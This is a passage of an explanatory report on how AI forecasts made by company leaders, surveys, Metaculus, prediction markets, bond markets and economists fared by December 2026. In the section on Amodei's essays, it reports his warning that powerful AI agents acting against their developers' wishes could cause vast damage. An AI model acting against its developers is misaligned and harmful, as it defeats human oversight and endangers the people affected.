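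Across the whole industry the forecast was wrong, and none of the surveys comes near 90%. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers in the middle of 2026. On average, they said that agents fully wrote 47% of their code, and that they wrote 38% with some AI help and 27% by hand. These averages add up to 112% because people chose from broad ranges, and scaling them down to 100% puts the agents' share at about 42%. Only about 22% of developers let agents write more than 80% of their code. In another survey, by the software company Sonar, developers who already used AI expected it to write or significantly assist with 65% of their code in 2027. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) explains that such figures can't be averaged into an industry-wide share because they cover different people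 and different kinds of code.

Redwood Research interpreted Dario Amodei's forecast of "three to six months" as a probability of about 65% that it would come true within six months. The 35% left for a miss gives a logarithmic score of 1.05, compared with 0.69 for a 50% forecast (lower is better). The error was modest for Anthropic's own code, especially since AI was writing almost none of it shortly before he spoke.

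Even a correct forecast would have implied a smaller gain in productivity than it seems to. Kwa notes that some of the extra code may be barely useful. Redwood Research guessed that engineers at a company where AI writes 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive. One reader found this surprising, because engineers are still responsible for the quality of the code they merge.

### The research intern

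On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines an intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks" under a person's direction, including tasks that would take an experienced researcher several days. *We now have an AI research intern* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman repeated the claim at the company's developer conference on 29 September.

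OpenAI published several figures in support. By mid-August its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in the research organisation, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since counting began in January 2025, although the company also had much more computing power by then. One team stopped holding help sessions because so few researchers came.

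Most of this measures how much researchers use agents. The success rates are better evidence, and they are less favorable. Over the previous six months, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning, though an intern wouldn't do much of it either.

OpenAI's October figures suggest that agents would succeed at about 14% of tasks lasting three working days. Agents succeeded at 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours, and three working days is about two doublings longer. This rough estimate assumes that success keeps falling with task length in the same way beyond the tasks OpenAI measured, and not all the tasks that researchers hand over are well defined.

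The definition has no minimum success rate. If the system only has to complete a task of several days sometimes, with human help, OpenAI met its goal on time, but a manager who expected an intern to finish most such tasks would say that it had not. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had met the goal "according to its own metrics", and Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result. The same problem will arise in March 2028 unless OpenAI says beforehand what kind of project its AI researcher must complete, and how often.

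### Six months becomes six to eighteen

Todd found that company leaders had been "only a little" too optimistic. A reader who assumed that whatever they expected in six months would take six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

Altman's forecast of an AI research intern fits the fast end of the rule, since he gave it about ten and a half months and OpenAI announced it after ten. Amodei's forecast about code fits if he meant code at Anthropic, where AI was writing close to 90% after seven months on the broadest count and had passed 80% after fourteen on the strictest. If he meant all code, the rule fails, because AI was writing about half of the industry's code when the eighteen months ended in September 2026. The rule also fails for OpenAI's forecast about discoveries, because it doesn't account for leaders who are too cautious.

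For longer-range forecasts, Todd's rule allows such a wide range of dates that it can hardly fail. If Musk's 2024 forecast may take up to three times as long as he said, the deadline moves from the end of 2025 to between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029, depending on when in 2024 he made it. Anthropic's date for powerful AI becomes a range from late 2026 to early 2031, and OpenAI's AI researcher could arrive as late as the start of 2033. Todd derived the rule from eighteen months of short-range forecasts, and there is no evidence yet that it works over several years.

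### How the dates moved

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks forecasters who have published at least two fairly precise dates. The forecasts are for when AI will be able to do most purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people, although FutureSearch notes that some of the forecasters use rather different definitions. The chart includes Amodei and Hassabis but not Altman or Musk. According to FutureSearch, most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions, and those who do seldom update them.

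Most people on the chart moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, Amodei then moved his to a later date, as did Kokotajlo, Lifland and the Metaculus community. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

Amodei's date for AI that matches Nobel Prize winners has moved fairly little, although critics have accused him of always saying that AI is two or three years away. He used that phrase in 2023 and again in early 2025, but in 2023 he meant AI that would seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation, which is a far easier target. In March 2025 he gave a range of 2027 to 2029 for the harder one. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) returned to the subject in January, and Semafor summarised his view as two years away, or early 2028. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* described powerful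 AI as likely if current trends lasted only another year or two, that is, until between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Anthropic's official date of late 2026 or early 2027 now looks too early even by his own account.

Amodei's latest essays are mostly about slowing AI development. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer and that companies must improve it more slowly. He also warned, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, that within six to twelve months, powerful AI agents acting against their developers' wishes could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. Altman agreed that companies should slow down. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation. If companies do slow down, his earlier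 dates will be harder to grade, because he never said whether he had assumed that development would continue at full speed.

### Inside knowledge or salesmanship?

The leaders may have done better than most outside forecasters because they know more. Anthropic's researchers were using its Mythos Preview model before the public knew what it could do. Leaders also control some of the outcomes they predict. Altman called the research intern and the AI researcher the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research programme, so his forecast was partly a plan to which he could assign people and chips.

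They also benefit from forecasting short timelines, which attract investors, customers and staff. Redwood Research points out that Amodei had reasons to suggest both that his forecast had come true and that AI was progressing quickly. The strongest evidence that such incentives bias his claims is his remark to Benioff, which described the current share of Anthropic's code written by AI rather than forecasting it. He should have known that share better than anyone outside the company, but he still overstated it. Anthropic later gave a lower figure for merged code in writing than its executives gave in interviews, so its documents deserve more trust than their spoken claims.

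A commercial motive can't explain everything, however. It would not make OpenAI underestimate its own discoveries, or lead Amodei, in 2025, to move his date later. He called for a slower pace while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a promise to slow down would not normally attract investors, though calling a product dangerously powerful could also advertise it.

Selection may matter as much as either motive. Amodei says that in 2019, when models could barely write a coherent paragraph, he and Anthropic's other founders predicted that AI would earn billions of dollars within five years. People who believed this started AI companies, and they now run large ones because progress was fast. If it had been slow, few people would be asking them for forecasts. Their success is some evidence of good judgment, but people who always expect fast progress and happened to be right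 this time would have succeeded too.

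## Open surveys, forecasting platforms and markets

The heads of AI companies have inside knowledge, but they also have a commercial interest in what they forecast. Open surveys, forecasting websites and betting markets accept forecasts from anyone, and most of them score those forecasts for accuracy.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

In late 2024 the website AI Digest invited the public to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, counts 421 respondents, most of whom came from AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. About 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. Half of respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, and three quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to something as bad as human extinction. The survey's definition of HLMI may have been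 less demanding than the one in the AI Impacts surveys, because the version of the question in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* covers only "every cognitive task", not physical work.

| Item | Late 2024 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research engineering (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
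| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

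Two of the starting scores jumped while the survey was open, because OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. This partly explains why the FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards, so the overall median fell between the two.

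Some of the outcomes are also less exact than they look. The RE-Bench result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven original tasks, and two newer models might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting and final scores don't measure quite the same thing.

The benchmark forecasts were least accurate for Cybench. Several respondents guessed too low because they thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified they guessed too high, expecting companies to push the score close to its ceiling.

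Respondents could also give a range that they thought was 80% likely to contain the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, which is good calibration for amateurs, but on revenue only 58% did.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent put the chance of a higher rating at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for biological, chemical and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three and dropped a fourth category, persuasion. The average Brier score on the three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Most of the error comes from the weapons forecast, where respondents had doubted that AI could give much help to people with only basic training.

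### Why the revenue forecast was too low

The organisers supplied a starting total of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By the end of that year, the total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents then assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

The two errors were about equally large. The outcome was 1.9 times the median forecast. The old starting figure accounts for a factor of 1.36 (6.4 ÷ 4.7), and the rest is because growth was 1.40 times the 3.4-fold increase the forecast implied. With the right starting figure and the same growth rate, the median would have been about $22 billion.

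Some respondents may have confused the yearly rate in December, which is that month's revenue times twelve, with total revenue for 2025. Cotra, who came third in the survey, says on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she did, but it made little difference to her forecast of $17 billion because she had multiplied the figure the organisers supplied. Of the 33 respondents who explained their revenue forecasts, only two clearly meant the whole year's total.

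### Short and long timelines

People who expected HLMI by 2030 did no better on the benchmark questions than people who expected it later. They averaged −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the others. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally skilled, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that, since the forecasters were about right on benchmarks, the world is naively on track for HLMI in 2030, their median date. But forecasters who expected HLMI later scored equally well, which weakens that inference.

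The project staff who agreed to be named did well. Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st, although Kokotajlo had answered before o3. Their worst errors came from expecting progress to be faster than it was. Their colleague Lifland kept his own entry anonymous because he chose the scoring method and ruled on the outcomes.

### The 2026 edition

AI Digest's survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January, asks about benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and coding uplift. The answers depend on where things stand on 31 December, but most of the measurable quantities have already passed the medians that Cotra, a well-informed forecaster, published on the same subjects in January.

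| Quantity | Cotra's median for end of 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon | 24 hours | Up to 27 hours (November) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 | 174 (November) |
| FrontierMath, without its hardest tier | About 80% | 94% (September) |
| Yearly revenue rate of the three companies | $110 billion | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic alone (July) |

Cotra had raised her revenue forecast sharply after the previous year's miss, but it may still prove too low, since Todd puts Anthropic alone at about $65 billion in September. Todd's own median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of the year was $225 billion, which now looks too high. Cotra was also about 80% confident that AI would still be unable to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science, but in 2026 it produced results of that standard.

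The answer to one survey question, the doubling time of METR's time horizon, can depend heavily on the rule used to calculate it. The organisers take every model that set a record in the preceding twelve months and fit a line to the logarithms of the horizons. In early 2026, play-money traders on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* gave 17% to the range from 3.5 to 4 months and 46% to anything longer. METR's November estimate of 3.6 months falls inside that range, but someone who compared January's record of 4 hours 49 minutes with November's 27 hours would get between four and five months. METR changed its tasks in between, and the rule allows a new set only if it is a clear successor of comparable difficulty, with Lifland making the final decision.

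Coding uplift will be harder still to settle, since estimates for the same year run from 1.04 to 4.

### Metaculus's two AGI questions

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. The easier one asks about "weakly general" AI. Its original wording, in *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, describes four abilities that a typical graduate has or could easily acquire. The harder question, which opened in August 2020, adds a robotics requirement and a much tougher conversation test. Both require a single integrated system to do everything, so a combination of separate specialised programs wouldn't qualify.

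| Question | Condition | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | Pass a text-only Turing test that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest | Arguably met |
| Easier | Score 90% on Winograd puzzles, which ask what a pronoun refers to | Met in substance |
| Easier | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten such exams | Score met in 2023; training rule impossible to check |
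| Easier | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | No qualifying demonstration known |
| Harder | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to unmask the machine | No qualifying test known |
| Harder | Assemble a detailed model car, such as a 1:8 Ferrari, from instructions written for people | No qualifying demonstration known |
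| Harder | Average 90% on a test such as MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject | Average met; minimum doubtful |
| Harder | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt | Probably within reach, but developers seldom report it |

Neither question appears to have resolved. The closest result to a pass on the easier Turing test came in March 2025, when people who chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took it for a human 73% of the time. They recognised the real humans less often, according to ZDNet Korea's *튜링테스트는 통과했지만…AI가 사람처럼 생각할 필요가 있을까*. The conversations lasted only five minutes, so they provide little evidence of how a model would do in the harder question's two-hour test.

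The 75% minimum on MMLU may be a flaw in the rule. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. A model that answered those questions correctly could be marked wrong and fall below the minimum.

The easier question may still be open mainly because nobody has put effort into the video game condition. It would resolve if a developer confidently and credibly stated that its system meets all the conditions. If people disputed the statement, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author would vote. The question resolves to the date when the system and its abilities became public, so a ruling in 2027 could give a date in 2026.

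### How the Metaculus date moved

The median for the harder question fell by about four decades and then rose slightly. The 2020 figure is only a rough guide because it comes from TechBullion (2026), a weak source that misstates the date in the 2023 researcher survey. The March 2026 figure comes from Longterm Wiki.

| Time | Median date | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | Not reported |
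| Before February 2025, with 1,421 forecasters | November 2031 | June 2027 to April 2042 |
| By February 2025, with 1,499 forecasters | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| 15 March 2026, with about 1,800 forecasters | September 2032 | Not reported |

The long fall coincided with the arrival of language models that could hold a conversation, pass exams and write programs, three of the four abilities the harder question requires. The later rise of about two and a half years could have happened without a loss of confidence. In early 2025 the community gave a 25% chance to arrival by October 2026. By mid-March 2026, about two thirds of that time had passed without the event. If the probability was spread evenly over those months, ruling out the ones that had passed would alone have moved the median from April 2030 to some time in 2032. Several hundred people also joined, and Metaculus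 gives recent forecasts more weight, so the causes are mixed.

Metaculus' easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, had a median of November 2027 when 1,516 people had answered it. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's invited panel gave 2050 for their own, broader definition of AGI. A "Metaculus date for AGI" is ambiguous unless the question is named. Even a system that assembled the model Ferrari and passed all the tests in Metaculus' harder question could still be unable to do most office jobs.

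Manifold has a copy of the harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, where 23 traders produced an expected date of 2036. This date is an average, so a small chance of very late dates makes it later than the median.

### Real money

Kalshi and Polymarket let people bet real money on AGI. TechBullion reports that in January 2026, Kalshi's price implied a 40% chance that OpenAI would achieve AGI by 2030, while Polymarket's price implied a 9% chance of AGI by 2027.

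Contracts like these often pay out when a company announces that it has AGI. This makes them easy to settle, but traders are then forecasting the announcement rather than AGI itself. A company might announce early to attract customers, or stay silent about a system that deserved the name because it feared regulation. Executives already use the word freely. Semafor reported in *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* that the head of Nvidia, among others, had recently said AGI was already here. That remark might have triggered a payout on a contract about Nvidia's announcements, but not on one about OpenAI's.

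Staff who know that an announcement is coming could also trade on it. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* that insider trading hurts other traders but makes prices more accurate. That is probably right for markets on whether the announcement will happen, but such trading adds no information about whether the company's claim is true.

Prices also differ from probabilities because traders have to lock up their money. At a price of 9 cents for "yes", a share in "no" costs 91 cents. If the deadline is a year away and a trader thinks the true chance is 5%, she expects to get back 95 cents, a return of 4.4%. A government bond pays nearly as much with no risk, so she may not buy, and the price stays at 9 cents. The problem is worse for later deadlines, unless the exchange pays interest on the stake.

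Most traders use these markets for topics other than AI. Alexander found that sport made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's. One Polymarket contract on how many times Elon Musk would tweet in a week had attracted $686,000.

### What bond prices imply

The bond market is far larger than prediction markets, and its investors have good reason to care about long-run growth. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term interest rates would already be high. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know. People have little reason to save if they expect AI to make them rich or to kill them, so either expectation would push interest rates up.

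In the standard model, the interest rate after inflation is

r = ρ + θg

where ρ is impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to a person as she gets richer. If θ is 1, someone ten times richer values an extra dollar a tenth as much. Certain growth of 30% a year would then push interest rates above 30%.

Investors are not certain, however, and a modest probability of transformative AI has a surprisingly small effect. Suppose a lender normally wants 1.5% a year after inflation, so she pays $64 today for $100 in thirty years. If she thinks there is some chance that by then she will be dead, or so rich that the $100 is worth nothing to her, she lowers the price she will pay in proportion to that chance.

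| Chance that the repayment is worthless to her | Price of $100 in 30 years | Yearly interest after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $64 | 1.5% |
| 10% | $58 | 1.9% |
| 25% | $48 | 2.5% |
| 50% | $32 | 3.9% |
| 90% | $6 | 9.6% |

Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about 1.5% at the start of 2023, when Chow and colleagues concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within thirty years. By 2025 the yield was about 2.5%. If AI had caused the whole increase, it would correspond to a 25% chance in this example, but central banks had raised rates and governments were borrowing heavily, so AI's share was probably much smaller. Yields at these levels are hard to reconcile with investors thinking transformative AI is nearly certain, but we can't tell from them whether investors give it a 10% chance or have never thought about it.

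Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by looking at bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means investors either lowered their expectations of growth or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. There were few releases, and other news also moves bond yields over several weeks, but the result does not support the idea that each new model persuaded investors that explosive growth was coming.

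Yields might also stay low even if investors expected transformative AI. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI, and people unsure whether they will benefit from it, may save more, which pushes rates down. Wealthy people might want more money after the transition if it buys a lasting share of a much larger economy. High yields could also be misread as a forecast of transformative AI, since companies that borrow hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres push rates up even if the AI they build turns out to be ordinary.

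Another objection is that investors may be wrong. Chow and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks so can profit by betting against long-term bonds. In the example above, if other investors raised their estimate of the chance from 25% to 50%, the bond's price would fall by a third, and the bet would pay off before AI had transformed anything. But the bettor has to keep paying to hold the position until the others change their minds, and can't know how many years that will take.

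## Economists and others who expect slow change

Most economists who have answered detailed surveys expect AI to become much more capable by 2030 but expect economic growth to stay close to its usual rate. They disagree with the AI Futures Project and the heads of AI companies mainly about how quickly people can put capable AI to use.

### Why a capable AI might change little at first

Electricity is the usual example. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but productivity in American factories surged only in the 1920s. A steam-powered factory drove all its machines from one central shaft, and an owner who merely swapped the steam engine for an electric motor gained little. The large gains came from new factories with a motor on every machine, and few owners wanted to scrap a working building for one. Computers similarly spread through American offices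 in the 1970s and 1980s, but productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s.

A second argument is that the slowest step limits the whole process. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) uses the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. Suppose discovery takes four years and testing takes eight. If AI made discovery instant, a new drug would take eight years instead of twelve, so the process would be only 1.5 times as fast.

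Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth this century at about even. In 2025 Erdil expected AI that could do any remote job to take about twenty more years. He doubts that benchmarks show how close such AI is. Benchmarks leave out the parts of a job that are hard to write down, such as remembering a year of dealings with a client or noticing a problem that nobody has mentioned. AI also does well at some tasks that people find hard, such as competition mathematics, while struggling with some that people find easy, so a high score on one kind of task is weak evidence about another.

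Another way to measure automation is by how much customers pay for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion in July 2026, while the world's workers earn roughly $60 trillion a year. Their revenue was therefore less than 0.2% of wages, which fits Erdil's view that AI still does little of the world's work. But if that revenue tripled every year, it would match today's wages in about six years, so this measure supports a twenty-year wait only if revenue growth soon slows sharply.

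### "Normal technology"

The best-known statement of the slow view is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They distinguish between inventing new methods, such as language models, building products with them, and adopting those products. Each stage has its own speed limit, and they expect transformative effects to take decades. In slides of the same name, Narayanan adds that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. For example, a model that handles 90% of invoices correctly may do well on a benchmark, but a company using it would still need somebody to check every invoice.

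*AI as Normal Technology* counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. Both are at level 8 on Nate Silver's scale, so a forecaster could give AI a high chance of reaching that level by 2040 and still agree with the essay. An interviewer for Persuasion (2026) objected that something as big as electricity sounds abnormal even if it takes decades. The essay differs from *AI 2027* mainly in expecting AI's effects to come slowly and people to stay in control, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI.

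In their November 2026 restatement, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they are founding a research organisation, STABL, partly to measure progress towards it. But they still expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly the transformation happens. They place themselves between people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who treat today's institutions as fixed. With drugs, for example, they would ask whether regulators could make testing faster.

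Kapoor and colleagues' main remaining doubt about capability concerns what they call a "growing chasm" between tasks that are easy to verify and open-ended ones. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents. The experiment covered only two case studies, so it is weak evidence of how wide the gap is, but the group plans to repeat such tests regularly with newer models.

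### Growth forecasts under three scenarios

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) tested whether economists doubt AI's progress or its economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

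The participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, using scenarios much like those the Forecasting Research Institute gives its monthly panel. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

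AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as people are today. On average, economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. Superforecasters gave slow progress 45% and rapid progress 13%. The public was slightly more inclined than either group to expect rapid progress.

The participants then forecast American growth, first overall and then assuming each scenario came true. The table gives median forecasts of average yearly growth. For each period, forecasts for the moderate scenario fell between the values in the two columns.

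| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

All four groups expected growth below 4% for 2025–29 even with rapid progress. In the scenario, though, AI becomes very capable only by 2030, so the later period is a better test of the effects they expect from it. For that period, only the economists forecast growth below 4%, but the AI specialists' forecast of 5.3% is still far from explosive growth.

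At the economists' 3.5% growth, the American economy would still be 25% larger by 2050 than in their overall forecast. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62% to 55%, and Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or about ten million jobs, to AI. The economists were unsure about all this, and their typical 80% range for growth was 1% to 7%.

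Even so, an extra percentage point of growth seems low for a world in which AI has been better than people at most work for nearly twenty years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists explained their forecasts by pointing to the decades that earlier technologies took, to ageing populations and trade wars, and to shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Some noted that no developed economy has sustained growth above 10%. These are good reasons to expect a delay, but a delay explains low growth in 2030 better than low growth in 2050. Participants who forecast the fastest growth mostly expected AI to bring scientific breakthroughs.

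Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run growth came mainly from different beliefs about what capable AI would do to the economy, and less from beliefs about when such AI would arrive. A new benchmark record should therefore change few economists' growth forecasts.

The sample is small and selective. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute calls the 69 economists "leading", but only two came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel Prize winners. Respondents were younger and more often European than those invited, although correcting for this barely changed the results.

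### Estimates from 0.07 points to 30%

Karger and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu for the lowest estimate. He calculated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined). He estimated that companies could profitably use AI for about 4.6% of work within ten years, and that it would cut the cost of that work by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade.

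If AI profitably took over 20% of work and cut its cost by 30%, the same calculation would give a gain of 6% over ten years, or about 0.6 points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also started from estimates of which tasks GPT-4 could do, but got 0.5 to 1.3 points a year by assuming faster adoption and more profitable uses. Acemoglu's low estimate depends as much on his assumptions about how quickly and profitably businesses will use AI as on the limits of AI in 2024. It also leaves out any chance that AI speeds up science.

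At the other extreme, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has suggested that economic growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). At 30% a year, an economy would grow in ten days by about as much as Acemoglu expected AI to raise productivity over ten years.

### Growth, productivity, jobs and business use in 2026

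The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). One quarter is weak evidence against economists who expect growth to average 2.5%, because quarterly growth varies widely. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts growth of 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and only 0.2% in the fourth. The first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4%, and the Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) attributes the revision largely to new data on software prices. The next estimate is due on 23 December.

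Part of the growth also came from building AI rather than using it. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that investment in information-processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4%. A new data centre adds to output during construction, even if its AI never raises productivity.

Productivity is therefore a better test, and it favours the economists. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives an average of 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. That improvement began three years before ChatGPT, and growth in the latest year was no higher than the average since late 2019. The later revision to output could add about 0.3 percentage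 points to the 2.1%, which would still not be a clear break from that average. Labour's share of output did fall to 53%, the lowest since records began in 1947.

These figures are too imprecise to test Acemoglu's estimate, because ordinary revisions to them are far larger than the effect he predicts, 0.07 percentage points a year. They are, however, evidence against forecasts of a large gain by now.

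The clearest evidence on jobs is a decline in employment among young people, but its cause is disputed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to others. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), they put the gap at 19%. Karger and colleagues describe a Danish study that found a similar decline, but no strong link between the decline and whether a young person's employer had adopted AI. Employers might have hired fewer beginners for other reasons, such as weak demand. The American result is consistent with AI affecting part of the job market, but not yet with AI transforming it.

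Businesses have adopted AI more slowly than the models have improved. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Deccan Herald's *AI adoption* cites a survey from early in the year in which 80% of firms reported no effect on productivity or employment, and quotes Sam Altman calling the spread of AI "surprisingly slow". Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a global PwC survey in which 14% of workers used generative AI daily and only 6% used agents that often.

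These results support the economists, but many people with short timelines expected them too. In Kokotajlo's scenario, AI automates research inside a single company before it changes the wider economy. Yudkowsky has said he expects growth of about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. Ordinary growth in 2026 therefore can't show whether such forecasts or Narayanan and Kapoor's are more accurate.

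### How sceptical forecasts about capability turned out

Sceptics have done worse at forecasting what AI can do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the best-known of them, was wrong to dismiss Eric Schmidt's forecast about mathematics. He has done better when disputing sweeping claims with short deadlines. He offered to bet against Elon Musk's 2024 forecast of AI smarter than any single human. Marcus reports in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk did not accept the bet, which Marcus would have won.

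| Sceptical forecast | Period | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus: AI will not be smarter than any single human | To the end of 2025 | Held |
| Marcus: AI will not do everything on his lists of hard tasks | To the end of 2025 | Held |
| Bouchard: almost no chance that AI reaches even the Forecasting Research Institute's slow scenario | To the end of 2030 | Failing on programming, open on household robots |
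| Narayanan and Kapoor: AI will not outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events | At least a decade | In serious doubt |
| Marcus and the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa: no AGI | To the end of 2029 | Open |

The second forecast is from *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, in which Marcus allowed that AI might do some of the tasks in time. He also wrote that nearly all his predictions since 2001 about the limits of neural networks had held true. That claim is harder to defend given the mathematics results.

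In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) report the sceptics' forecast about geopolitics and give a 60% chance that AI will prove it wrong by the end of November 2026. AI has since roughly caught up with skilled human forecasters. In The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Dan Schwarz, who heads the forecasting company FutureSearch, calls AI at least competitive with teams of people but leaves open whether it is better. Matching people doesn't refute the sceptics' forecast, but most of the decade it covers remains, so it will hold only if AI stops improving at roughly the human level.

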